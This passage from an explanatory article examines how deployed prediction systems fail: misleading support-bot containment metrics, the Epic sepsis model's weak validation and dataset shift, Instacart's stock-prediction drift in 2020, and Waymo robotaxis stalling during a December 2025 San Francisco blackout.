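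The March announcement included two further measures: the assistant usually responded in under five seconds, and most people who gave feedback reported a good experience. Response time measures service health. The feedback came only from people who chose to give it, and an owner locked out of the app may have had no chance to do so. A thief who had just received a reset link would have had reason to give a positive rating.

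### When giving up counts as success

Companies that use bots to reduce their staff's workload often track two other numbers. The containment rate is the share of conversations that begin with the bot and end without a transfer to a person. The deflection rate is the share of requests that a bot or help page handles instead of staff. Definitions vary between companies. Both numbers help estimate costs, but a conversation or request can count toward them even if the customer's problem wasn't solved.

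In the invented example below, a company moves the option to speak to a person deeper into the menu. Its staff solve the problem of every caller who reaches them.

| 1,000 callers | Option easy to find | Option hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Caller reaches a person | 250 | 100 |
| Caller gives up | 150 | 300 |
| Containment rate | 75% | 90% |
| Callers who get help | 85% | 70% |

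Containment rises by 15 points even though the bot hasn't improved, and the share of callers who get help falls by the same amount. Some of those who gave up will call again. If they give up a second time, the company records another contained conversation, so one unsolved problem can raise the containment rate twice.

If a company gives customers no way to reach a person, its containment rate is 100% however well or badly the bot works. People whose Instagram accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. Meta has not published a containment rate for the assistant, so these complaints do not show that it used that measure to manage the service. But a high rate would not have been evidence that the service worked.

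Customers who give up on a company's support may look for help elsewhere. In 2024, 41 attorneys general wrote to Meta about hijacked accounts. *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta to Protect*, an announcement by their national association, NAAG, explains that users who struggled to get help from Meta had turned to their state's attorney general. Meta's own dashboard would not have counted the complaints they made there.

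### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Deflection is harder to measure than containment, because nobody can observe how many people would have called without the bot. A company can compare this month's calls with last month's, but calls also rise and fall with the season, billing dates and technical faults.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced cuts to customer service jobs in 2025 based on a claim of this kind. It said that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls to its staff. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors when it decided the jobs were not needed.

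The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If a bot answers thousands of calls but total calls rise by more than that, staff are busier than before, though less busy than they would have been without it. The bot is helping in that case, but this doesn't justify cutting jobs.

A fall in calls can also exaggerate the fall in work, because bots tend to take the easy ones. Suppose a call centre receives 600 simple calls of 3 minutes each and 400 difficult ones of 12 minutes, which makes 6,600 minutes of work. A bot takes over 500 of the simple calls. Staff now answer half as many calls, but they still have 5,100 minutes of work, a reduction of only 23%. If the company cut half of the staff, the rest could not keep up. (These figures are invented and do not describe the bank.)

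The bank's reversal is good evidence that it misjudged how many staff it needed. It is weaker evidence about whether the bot solved callers' problems, because the dispute was about workload. A company could test this by sending a random sample of callers straight to staff and the rest to the bot, then asking both groups a week later whether their problem was solved and how often they had called. The company would have to include callers who hung up.

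For account recovery, the company should send the follow-up question to the email address or phone number that was on the account before the request, because otherwise the answer may come from the person who stole the account.

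## The Epic sepsis model before and during COVID-19

Unlike the people who gamed the systems described so far, hospital patients had no similar reason to influence the Epic sepsis model, a program that warns staff when someone may be developing a dangerous reaction to infection. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what was wrong with them. The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic, although the main evidence for this wasn't published until 2021.

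### What the model predicts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to government figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But sepsis is hardest to recognise early, because fever and a fast pulse have many other causes.

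Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, and hundreds of hospitals adopted its sepsis model. The first version was a logistic regression. It multiplied each input by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

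The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes from whatever is in the record. If the score reaches a threshold, staff get an alert and decide whether the patient needs closer monitoring, tests or treatment. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's operations committee chose 6.

### Michigan's evaluation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Some counts below come from subtracting one published figure from another.

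| Hospital stays at Michigan, threshold 6 | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It also flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis (the false-positive rate). Precision was 12%, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. (The journal first printed 15 patients, which *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected.) In most of the cases that the model caught, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. The model caught 183 cases in which the patient did not, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

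The researchers also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks patients regardless of the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, counting a tie as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

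Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought the gap came mainly from how Epic defined sepsis, and did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that each hospital needs to tune the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have increased the number of missed cases, already 1,709, and would not have changed the AUC. Michigan also used the researchers' threshold, 6, for its own alerts.

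Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a fairer defence, because early treatment could have saved some of them. Its strength depends on what else staff could have done with the time spent on the other 6,788 flagged stays, and on how soon they would have started ignoring alerts that were usually wrong.

### Fewer patients, more alerts

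In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned each system's data to the week of its first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day, using a threshold of 6.

| Daily figures for all 24 hospitals | Patients | Alerts | Share with an alert |
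|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

After three weeks, patient numbers had fallen by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but alerts had risen by 43%. The cancellations partly explain why a higher share of patients triggered alerts, since planned-surgery patients are usually healthier than emergency patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the other 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts as before, equal to 14% of those patients. The remaining patients must have been sicker than the ones they replaced, or different in some other way that raised their scores.

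Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, as the number of alerts was rising. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. The pause may have been sensible even if many were right. Hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, which needs antibiotics, and the nurses who had to answer them were already caring for unusually sick patients. The hospital later resumed alerts from the first version of the model, then changed to a newer version in November 2024.

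### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x be a patient's inputs, such as temperature and blood pressure, and let y be 1 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not. P(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(y|x) is the probability of sepsis given those inputs.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The mix of patients, P(x), almost certainly changed in 2020, when the hospitals lost many of their healthier patients. If nothing else had changed, a patient with a given temperature and blood pressure would have been as likely to have sepsis as before. The extra alerts would then have reflected extra risk, and precision should have stayed the same or improved.

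In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. Sepsis becomes rarer or more common, while patients with sepsis have the same range of symptoms as before, and so do patients without it. The effect on precision follows from the formula

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have sepsis. The example below takes its first row from the rounded Michigan figures. The halving of prevalence is invented.

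| Prevalence | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Precision | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 13% | 18.1% |
| 3.5% | 12 | 164 | 7% | 17.6% |

As in the card fraud example, precision falls with no change in the model, here by almost half. The number of alerts drops by only about 3%, so an engineer who tracked only that number would hardly notice the problem.

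The same arithmetic makes label shift an unlikely explanation for what happened in 2020. If prevalence rose fivefold, to 35%, the share of patients with an alert would rise from 18% to only about 23%, because the model misses most cases and flags many people without sepsis. In the 24 hospitals the share more than doubled. (That study counted daily alerts, so the comparison with whole hospital stays is approximate.)

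Label shift also changes P(y|x), but an engineer can calculate the change. Halving prevalence from 7% to 3.5% multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) by about 0.48, so a patient whose risk was 20% now has a risk of about 11%. Multiplying the predicted odds by the same factor corrects the scores.

In concept drift, the relation between inputs and answer, P(y|x), changes, and this adjustment cannot fix that. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blamed concept drift for the trouble at Michigan, though they used the broader term dataset shift. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off. They wrote that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a feverish patient in April 2020 was much more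 likely than before to have a virus. But they also mentioned changes in patients' demographics, which would be covariate shift, and they gave no measurements that separate the two.

Whether an alert for a COVID-19 patient was correct depends partly on what counts as sepsis, because viruses can cause it too. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found sepsis linked to the coronavirus in 28.2% of the hospital stays of infected patients. An alert for a feverish COVID-19 patient could well have been correct if any sepsis counts, but it was usually a false alarm if only bacterial sepsis does. The nurses were using the bacterial definition, because an alert was supposed to lead to treatment for a bacterial infection.

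Michigan could test this with its records. Engineers could take patients with the same score, or preferably the same inputs, from before and during the first wave and compare the share in each group that had bacterial sepsis. Similar shares would suggest covariate shift, and a much lower share during the wave would suggest concept drift.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. Comparing AUCs would not show that difference. If every infected patient's score rose by five points, the order within that group and its AUC would stay the same, but many more scores would cross the threshold.

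### How input drift tests work

Software that monitors a hospital's inputs compares a recent window, perhaps the last 14 days, with a reference sample, such as last year's patients. For a single numerical input, one common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible value v, the software calculates the share of patients at or below v in both samples, F_old(v) and F_new(v), and finds the largest gap between them:

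D = max |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|.

The test raises an alarm if D, the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is larger than chance would normally produce. Suppose 90% of last year's patients had a temperature of 38°C or less, compared with 80% now, and the gap is widest at that temperature. Then D is 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the limit at the usual 5% significance level is about 0.06, so the test detects the change. With 100 patients in each, the limit is about 0.19, so the test misses the same change. Other methods compare many inputs at once, for instance by training a second model to tell old records from new ones. If that model does better than chance, the inputs have changed.

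These tests often raise alarms when no harm has occurred. A hospital that tests 100 unchanged inputs every week at the 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms a week. A real change in an input may also be harmless, because the model gives that input little weight or already works well for the new kind of patient.

A drift test can also miss a harmful change. In the example where sepsis becomes half as common, only 3.5% of patients move from one group to the other, so D cannot exceed 0.035 for any input. A test with 1,000 patients in each sample would usually miss this change, even though it cut precision from 13% to 7%. Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. For example, the same number of people can arrive with a fever in two successive months, with the same temperatures, even if most had a bacterial infection in the first month and a virus in the second.

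*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a study of drift monitoring in hospitals, gives an example of this difficulty. The researchers detected a shift when one hospital changed how many of two kinds of blood test it ran, but not when two others upgraded their test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues list that same upgrade as an example of dataset shift, because it changes how doctors should interpret a detectable level. The upgrade may not have made any prediction worse, but a hospital couldn't have relied on the drift test to find out.

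Checking performance directly is more informative and, for sepsis, fairly quick, because most patients leave hospital within days or weeks. Dutta and colleagues calculated the weekly AUC of Epic's newer model from March to August 2024 and found no sign of drift. Over longer periods, even ordinary changes in medicine can affect performance. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model fitted to intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have earlier.

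At Michigan, nurses gave the warning. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for staff to report such problems and telling them what came of their reports. They also suggest that hospitals first run a model with its scores hidden from clinicians, to check it on their own patients.

### Doctors' orders as inputs

The sepsis model also had a weakness unrelated to the pandemic, which researchers call label leakage. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis, so the score could rise after a doctor had already recognized the problem it was supposed to flag.

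Kamran and colleagues measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. They looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then took each patient's highest score up to one of three cut-off times.

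| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 is no use to a doctor because it includes scores from after the onset of sepsis. The 0.62 is close to the earlier Michigan result. When Kamran and colleagues left out the scores from after staff first suspected sepsis, the model did no better than chance.

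Leakage probably accounts for only part of that last drop. Any model does worse earlier in a stay, when the record contains less information. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders at the first suspicion of sepsis, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. The extra 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model relied on what doctors had already done.

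When Kamran and colleagues counted scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, including those that followed a blood test, the AUC was 0.55, slightly better than chance. An alert could still be useful after a doctor has ordered a test, because the doctor may be hesitating over treatment, but these scores are too weak to be much help. All these results come from one hospital.

### Treatment that changes the record

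A model can look less accurate when its alerts help patients. In an invented example, the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted, and early treatment prompted by the alerts prevents it in 20 of them. The hospital's records then show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the model's precision appears to be 20%, although 40 of the flagged patients were in danger.

Retraining the model on these records can harm patients. The new model learns that patients with such readings develop sepsis 20% of the time, and gives them lower scores. If the scores fall below the alert threshold, staff are no longer alerted, fewer patients receive early treatment, and the sepsis cases that treatment had been preventing occur again. Stripe limits a similar loop by letting some risky payments through, but a hospital can't leave patients with suspected sepsis untreated to find out whether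 they develop it.

The loop can also make a model look better than it is. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition, a computer search of the records counts a patient as having a suspected infection if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics at about the same time, and as having sepsis if an organ also began to fail around then. If a patient's kidneys are failing for a different reason, and a false alert persuades the doctor to take a blood culture and start antibiotics as a precaution, the patient meets the definition and the alert is counted as correct. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so a case that both the model and the doctors miss doesn't count against the model.

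A model's predictions can become more accurate because they cause harm. If a hospital gave less intensive care to patients whom a model rated as unlikely to survive, more of them would die, and the records would match the model's predictions.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It is trained on Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes, and hospitals can train it on their own patients before using it. Local training deals with one kind of distribution shift, the difference between the hospitals that supplied Epic's data and the hospital that buys the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis,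 more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of the two versions. It evaluates both on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including visits by emergency patients who went home the same day.

| Range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
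|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version performed better at every site, and the AUC Epic reported for it, 0.83 to 0.86, was in line with the independent result. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it relies far less on doctors' orders than the original did. In the cases it caught, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

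Most alerts were still false. One site needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60% sensitivity and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most cases. Scores in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

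The new version was already producing alerts during the study, and these may have influenced clinicians' orders for the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. Wong and colleagues found no change from each hospital's earlier sepsis rate, which is somewhat reassuring. But those hospitals had already used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates could be distorted in the same way.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the new version silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and between 0.85 and 0.94 for two other official definitions. At a balanced threshold, it caught 82% of cases, flagged 21% of all visits and had a precision of 11%. Excluding scores recorded after an order for antibiotics or cultures did not change the Sepsis-3 result. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate test lowered the AUC to 0.75, so the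 model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

The headline AUC is also higher because it includes patients who are easy to rank. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Most sepsis cases were among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, and for this group the AUC was 0.75. An evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi (2025), which Dutta and colleagues cite, covered a single emergency department and found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one. Neither result can be compared directly with the 0.63 from Michigan, which came from admitted patients.

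Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

There is much less evidence about whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested a benefit from Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. The study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis tend to record milder cases, which lowers the death rate among patients recorded as having sepsis even if nobody's chance of survival has improved.

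## Grocery stock in March 2020 and dark traffic lights in December 2025

The pandemic that led Michigan's hospital to turn off its sepsis alerts also disrupted a model at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Instacart found out within hours whether a prediction was right, so it could retrain the model on what had happened in the shops that week. Waymo's driverless taxis faced a faster change in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and the company had no time to retrain anything before the lights came back.

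### Predicting what is on the shelf

Instacart's customers order through an app, and workers called shoppers collect the goods from supermarkets. An item can sell out before the shopper arrives, so Instacart uses a model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a particular product in a particular store. The inputs include the time, the day of the week and data about the item, according to VentureBeat. The ground truth comes from the shoppers, who either scan the item or mark it "not found", according to a later Instacart engineering article.

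Raising the threshold for offering an item increases the found rate, which is the share of ordered items that shoppers find, but leaves customers fewer products to choose from. If the app hides an item, nobody orders it, so no shopper reports that it is back on the shelf. This is the same gap that a blocked card payment leaves in a fraud model's data, although a store's own stock records can partly fill it.

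### From 93% to 61%

Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that a metric for how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. It is unclear from his wording whether this was the model's accuracy or the found rate, meaning the share of ordered items that shoppers found. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, the chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, described "nearly a 30% drop in ordered items being found", which is close enough to Vanian's figures to suggest the found rate. The two measures can differ because a model that gives toilet paper a 50% chance of being found is accurate if shoppers find it half the time, even though half of the customers who order it won't get it.

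Whichever number Vanian had, the predictions did get worse. Instacart wrote in another article that the gap between predicted and actual availability had widened. The company had trained the model on several weeks in which people bought toilet paper only occasionally, and then they began to stockpile it. This was concept drift, because the same product in the same store on the same weekday no longer had the same chance of being in stock.

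Instacart responded by shortening the period from which it took training data. Schaaf said the company had cut it from 30 days to one week, and in some cases to three days. Vanian reported up to ten days. Both could be right, since his article appeared in June and the company may have lengthened the period again by then. Instacart also began to run the model every hour instead of every two or three. Running it more often gives the app more recent scores, but changing what the model has learned requires retraining.

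By June the metric was back to about 85%, so Instacart had recovered three-quarters of the loss. The shorter window can't account for all of the recovery, because the company had also adjusted the model's settings, added "out of stock" badges and removed doubtful items from search results, and stores had presumably restocked some shelves. Removing doubtful items raises the found rate even if the model is no better.

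Changing the threshold is also much quicker than retraining. Instacart explained that its models respond slowly to abrupt changes because they need enough observations first. In the meantime, it can raise or lower the threshold for one retailer, place or category. If paper goods are running out in one city, a higher threshold immediately hides those whose availability is doubtful, including some that are in stock.

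### What a short window costs

A short window contains less data, so chance affects the result more. Suppose a store gets four reports a day on one product. The product was on the shelf 90% of the time until five days ago, and 40% of the time since. A simple model estimates availability as the share of "found" reports in its window. If the true probability p is steady, the typical chance error (the standard error) with n reports is √[p(1 − p)/n].

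| Invented example | Reports | Average estimate now (truth: 40%) | Chance error now | Chance error if availability had stayed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day window | 120 | 82% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 10-day window | 40 | 65% | 6 points | 5 points |
| 3-day window | 12 | 40% | 14 points | 9 points |

The 30-day window gives a very stable estimate, but it is more than twice the true figure. The three-day window is right on average after the fall, but in quiet times its error is about three times that of the longest window. It may also contain no weekend days, although the model uses the day of the week as an input.

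The problem is worst for rarely bought products. Most items in Instacart's catalogue had few or no shopper reports, so three days of data would contain nothing about many of them. Instacart's real model could learn from similar items, which reduces the problem, but the same trade-off applied.

Instacart later replaced the single time window with a three-part design. The first part makes a general estimate from 7 to 180 days of data. A week of reports from one store may be enough for a common item such as organic bananas, while a rare item may require 180 days of reports from stores nationwide. The second part estimates how far the past 12 hours to 30 days depart from that baseline. The third uses the latest report, so if a shopper has just found an empty shelf, it accounts for how long restocking usually takes. Only about 1% of items had a report recent enough for the third part. Instacart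 said the design did better in tests and cut computing costs by about 80%, but did not publish its accuracy.

### A fraud tactic that ends before the labels arrive

Shortening the window works only if recent data have labels. An operator's total delay includes the wait for labels, the time engineers take to notice the change, and the time to retrain, test and release the model. The table compares a shelf model with a card fraud model whose labels come from chargebacks after six weeks.

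| Invented example | Shelf model | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for ground truth | Same day | 42 days |
| Noticing the change | 2 days | 2 days |
| Retraining | 1 day | 1 day |
| Testing | 3 days | 3 days |
| Release | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 7 days | 49 days |

Suppose thieves begin a new tactic on day 0 and drop it after three weeks. The first chargebacks arrive on day 42, and the retrained model enters service on day 49, four weeks after the thieves stopped. It may then refuse honest customers whose purchases resemble the old fraud. Even if retraining took no time, the model would not be ready until day 48.

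The new model would still be useful if the thieves returned to the old tactic, as long as its training data included examples of it. With a four-week window of confirmed payments, the last examples would drop out on day 91, leaving the model with no record of the tactic if thieves used it again.

An operator can act sooner by using earlier but less complete evidence. The bank in the 2022 study blocked most defrauded cards within ten days. If the operator in the example retrained on reports from the first ten days, the model would be ready on day 17, with four days of the tactic left. But those reports cover frauds that somebody noticed quickly, so a model trained on them may miss frauds that take longer to notice. Investigators who spot a pattern could also write a temporary rule by hand, much as Instacart changes a threshold.

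### Retraining more often

If labels take a long time to arrive, retraining daily instead of monthly helps less than one might expect. With a 42-day wait for labels, the newest labelled data in a model retrained monthly are between 42 and 72 days old, or 57 on average. Daily retraining reduces the average to about 43 days, and no schedule can reduce it below 42. Testing and release add the same amount to both the daily and monthly figures.

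Each new version can also introduce a mistake, such as a broken data feed that engineers don't notice. If 1% of releases had a serious fault that got through testing, and the faults were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 11% with monthly releases, 41% with weekly ones and 97% with daily ones. The 1% is invented, and automated tests could make the rate much lower if they keep pace with the releases.

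Frequent retraining on recent data also makes it easier for an attacker to influence the model. In the shelf example, 20 false "found" reports filed within three days would make up 14% of the reports in the 30-day window but 63% in the three-day window. A thief could do something similar with stolen cards by making small payments that the owners overlook, because operators eventually label undisputed payments as genuine. Operators can limit the damage by capping how much any one account contributes to the training data, testing each new model on older cases as well as recent ones, and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

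These risks were probably worth taking at Instacart in March 2020, when the old model was badly wrong and new labels came in every day. They are harder to justify in the fraud example, where daily retraining means about 30 times as many releases for data that are two weeks newer.

### Dark signals as four-way stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars already had a rule to treat a junction with a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

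But sometimes a car also sends a request for a human remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and said they had worked in smaller outages. A car that waits a few seconds at one broken signal delays few people and avoids the danger of driving into cross traffic.

Some signals were dark by noon. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. It didn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed, but nightfall and heavier traffic may have made the cars less certain.

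### Why the requests piled up

A small team can support a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 300 cars each make one request an hour, or 5 a minute in total. Ten assistants who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute about once in 23 years.

A blackout makes the requests arrive together, because the same outage darkens the signals for every car in the area. If each car now needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving, the assistants cannot keep up. They still answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 300 cars gets an answer once every 15 minutes. Each car drives for 10 of those minutes and waits for 5, so about 100 cars are standing still at any moment.

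| Invented example, ten assistants | Cars | Driving time between requests | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 300 | 60 minutes | Under a minute | 2 or 3 |
| Blackout | 300 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Blackout, larger fleet | 600 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| Blackout, fewer requests | 300 | 20 minutes | Under a minute | About 7 |

Doubling the fleet without hiring more assistants quadruples the number of stationary cars. Halving the requests nearly eliminates the queue, so a small change to the cars' software could prevent most of the stops. The real situation was worse because some robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out. Assistants might have had to free particular cars first, and handling each request separately does not produce the right order.

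### An ambulance and 31 calls

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or emergency workers had to move it. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report of a city hearing by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), put the manual retrievals at 63. It also mentioned more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is evidently the number of stops, not cars.

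According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city staff identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, although the city had already sent two messages telling the companies to keep their cars out of the area. The agency warned that its records were incomplete and that it could not always separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

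Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, but the city's records show problems during that time. Firefighters who reached the substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way, though the filing doesn't establish that a dark signal had stopped it.

Waymo's emergency hotline also had too few people to answer it. Dispatchers made 31 calls between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. Waymo had some warning from another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting effective help and the mayor had to text the company before it dealt with the problem.

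### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the crossings, which the cars mostly handled. But the management failure is hard to separate from the software design, because engineers had written the instruction to stop and wait for an answer, with no exception for when hundreds of cars were waiting.

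Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. Neither change requires retraining on new labelled data after a power cut begins. This is sensible, because even retraining on the shelf model's seven-day schedule would be far too slow for a fault that causes harm within an evening.

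Fewer requests could make the cars less safe if the assistants' answers had been preventing collisions. Waymo could test this by counting how often assistants told cars not to proceed. If they almost never did, the requests added delay and little protection. Waymo hasn't published this figure. At the hearing in March 2026, it also declined to give the ratio of remote assistants to cars or say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic. Waymo representative Sam Cooper conceded that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

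Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed and argued that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Koopman called for proof that the companies could handle an earthquake. Cummings and Koopman have the stronger case, because an earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and overload the phone network at once.

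California has since required companies to respond to emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lets local officials issue electronic orders to clear an area. The 30-second limit directly addresses the hotline failure, but answering quickly won't move a car if nobody is free to take control of it.

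Heavy rain caused a similar problem in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) described cars that stopped on flooded streets and blocked junctions until the company suspended its service. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Cars that are more cautious about water are less likely to drive into it but more likely to stop at the same time in a storm. A blackout marker can't help with that. Waymo could instead stop sending cars to an area once a set number are waiting there, whatever the cause.

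## Health-care cost used as a measure of health need

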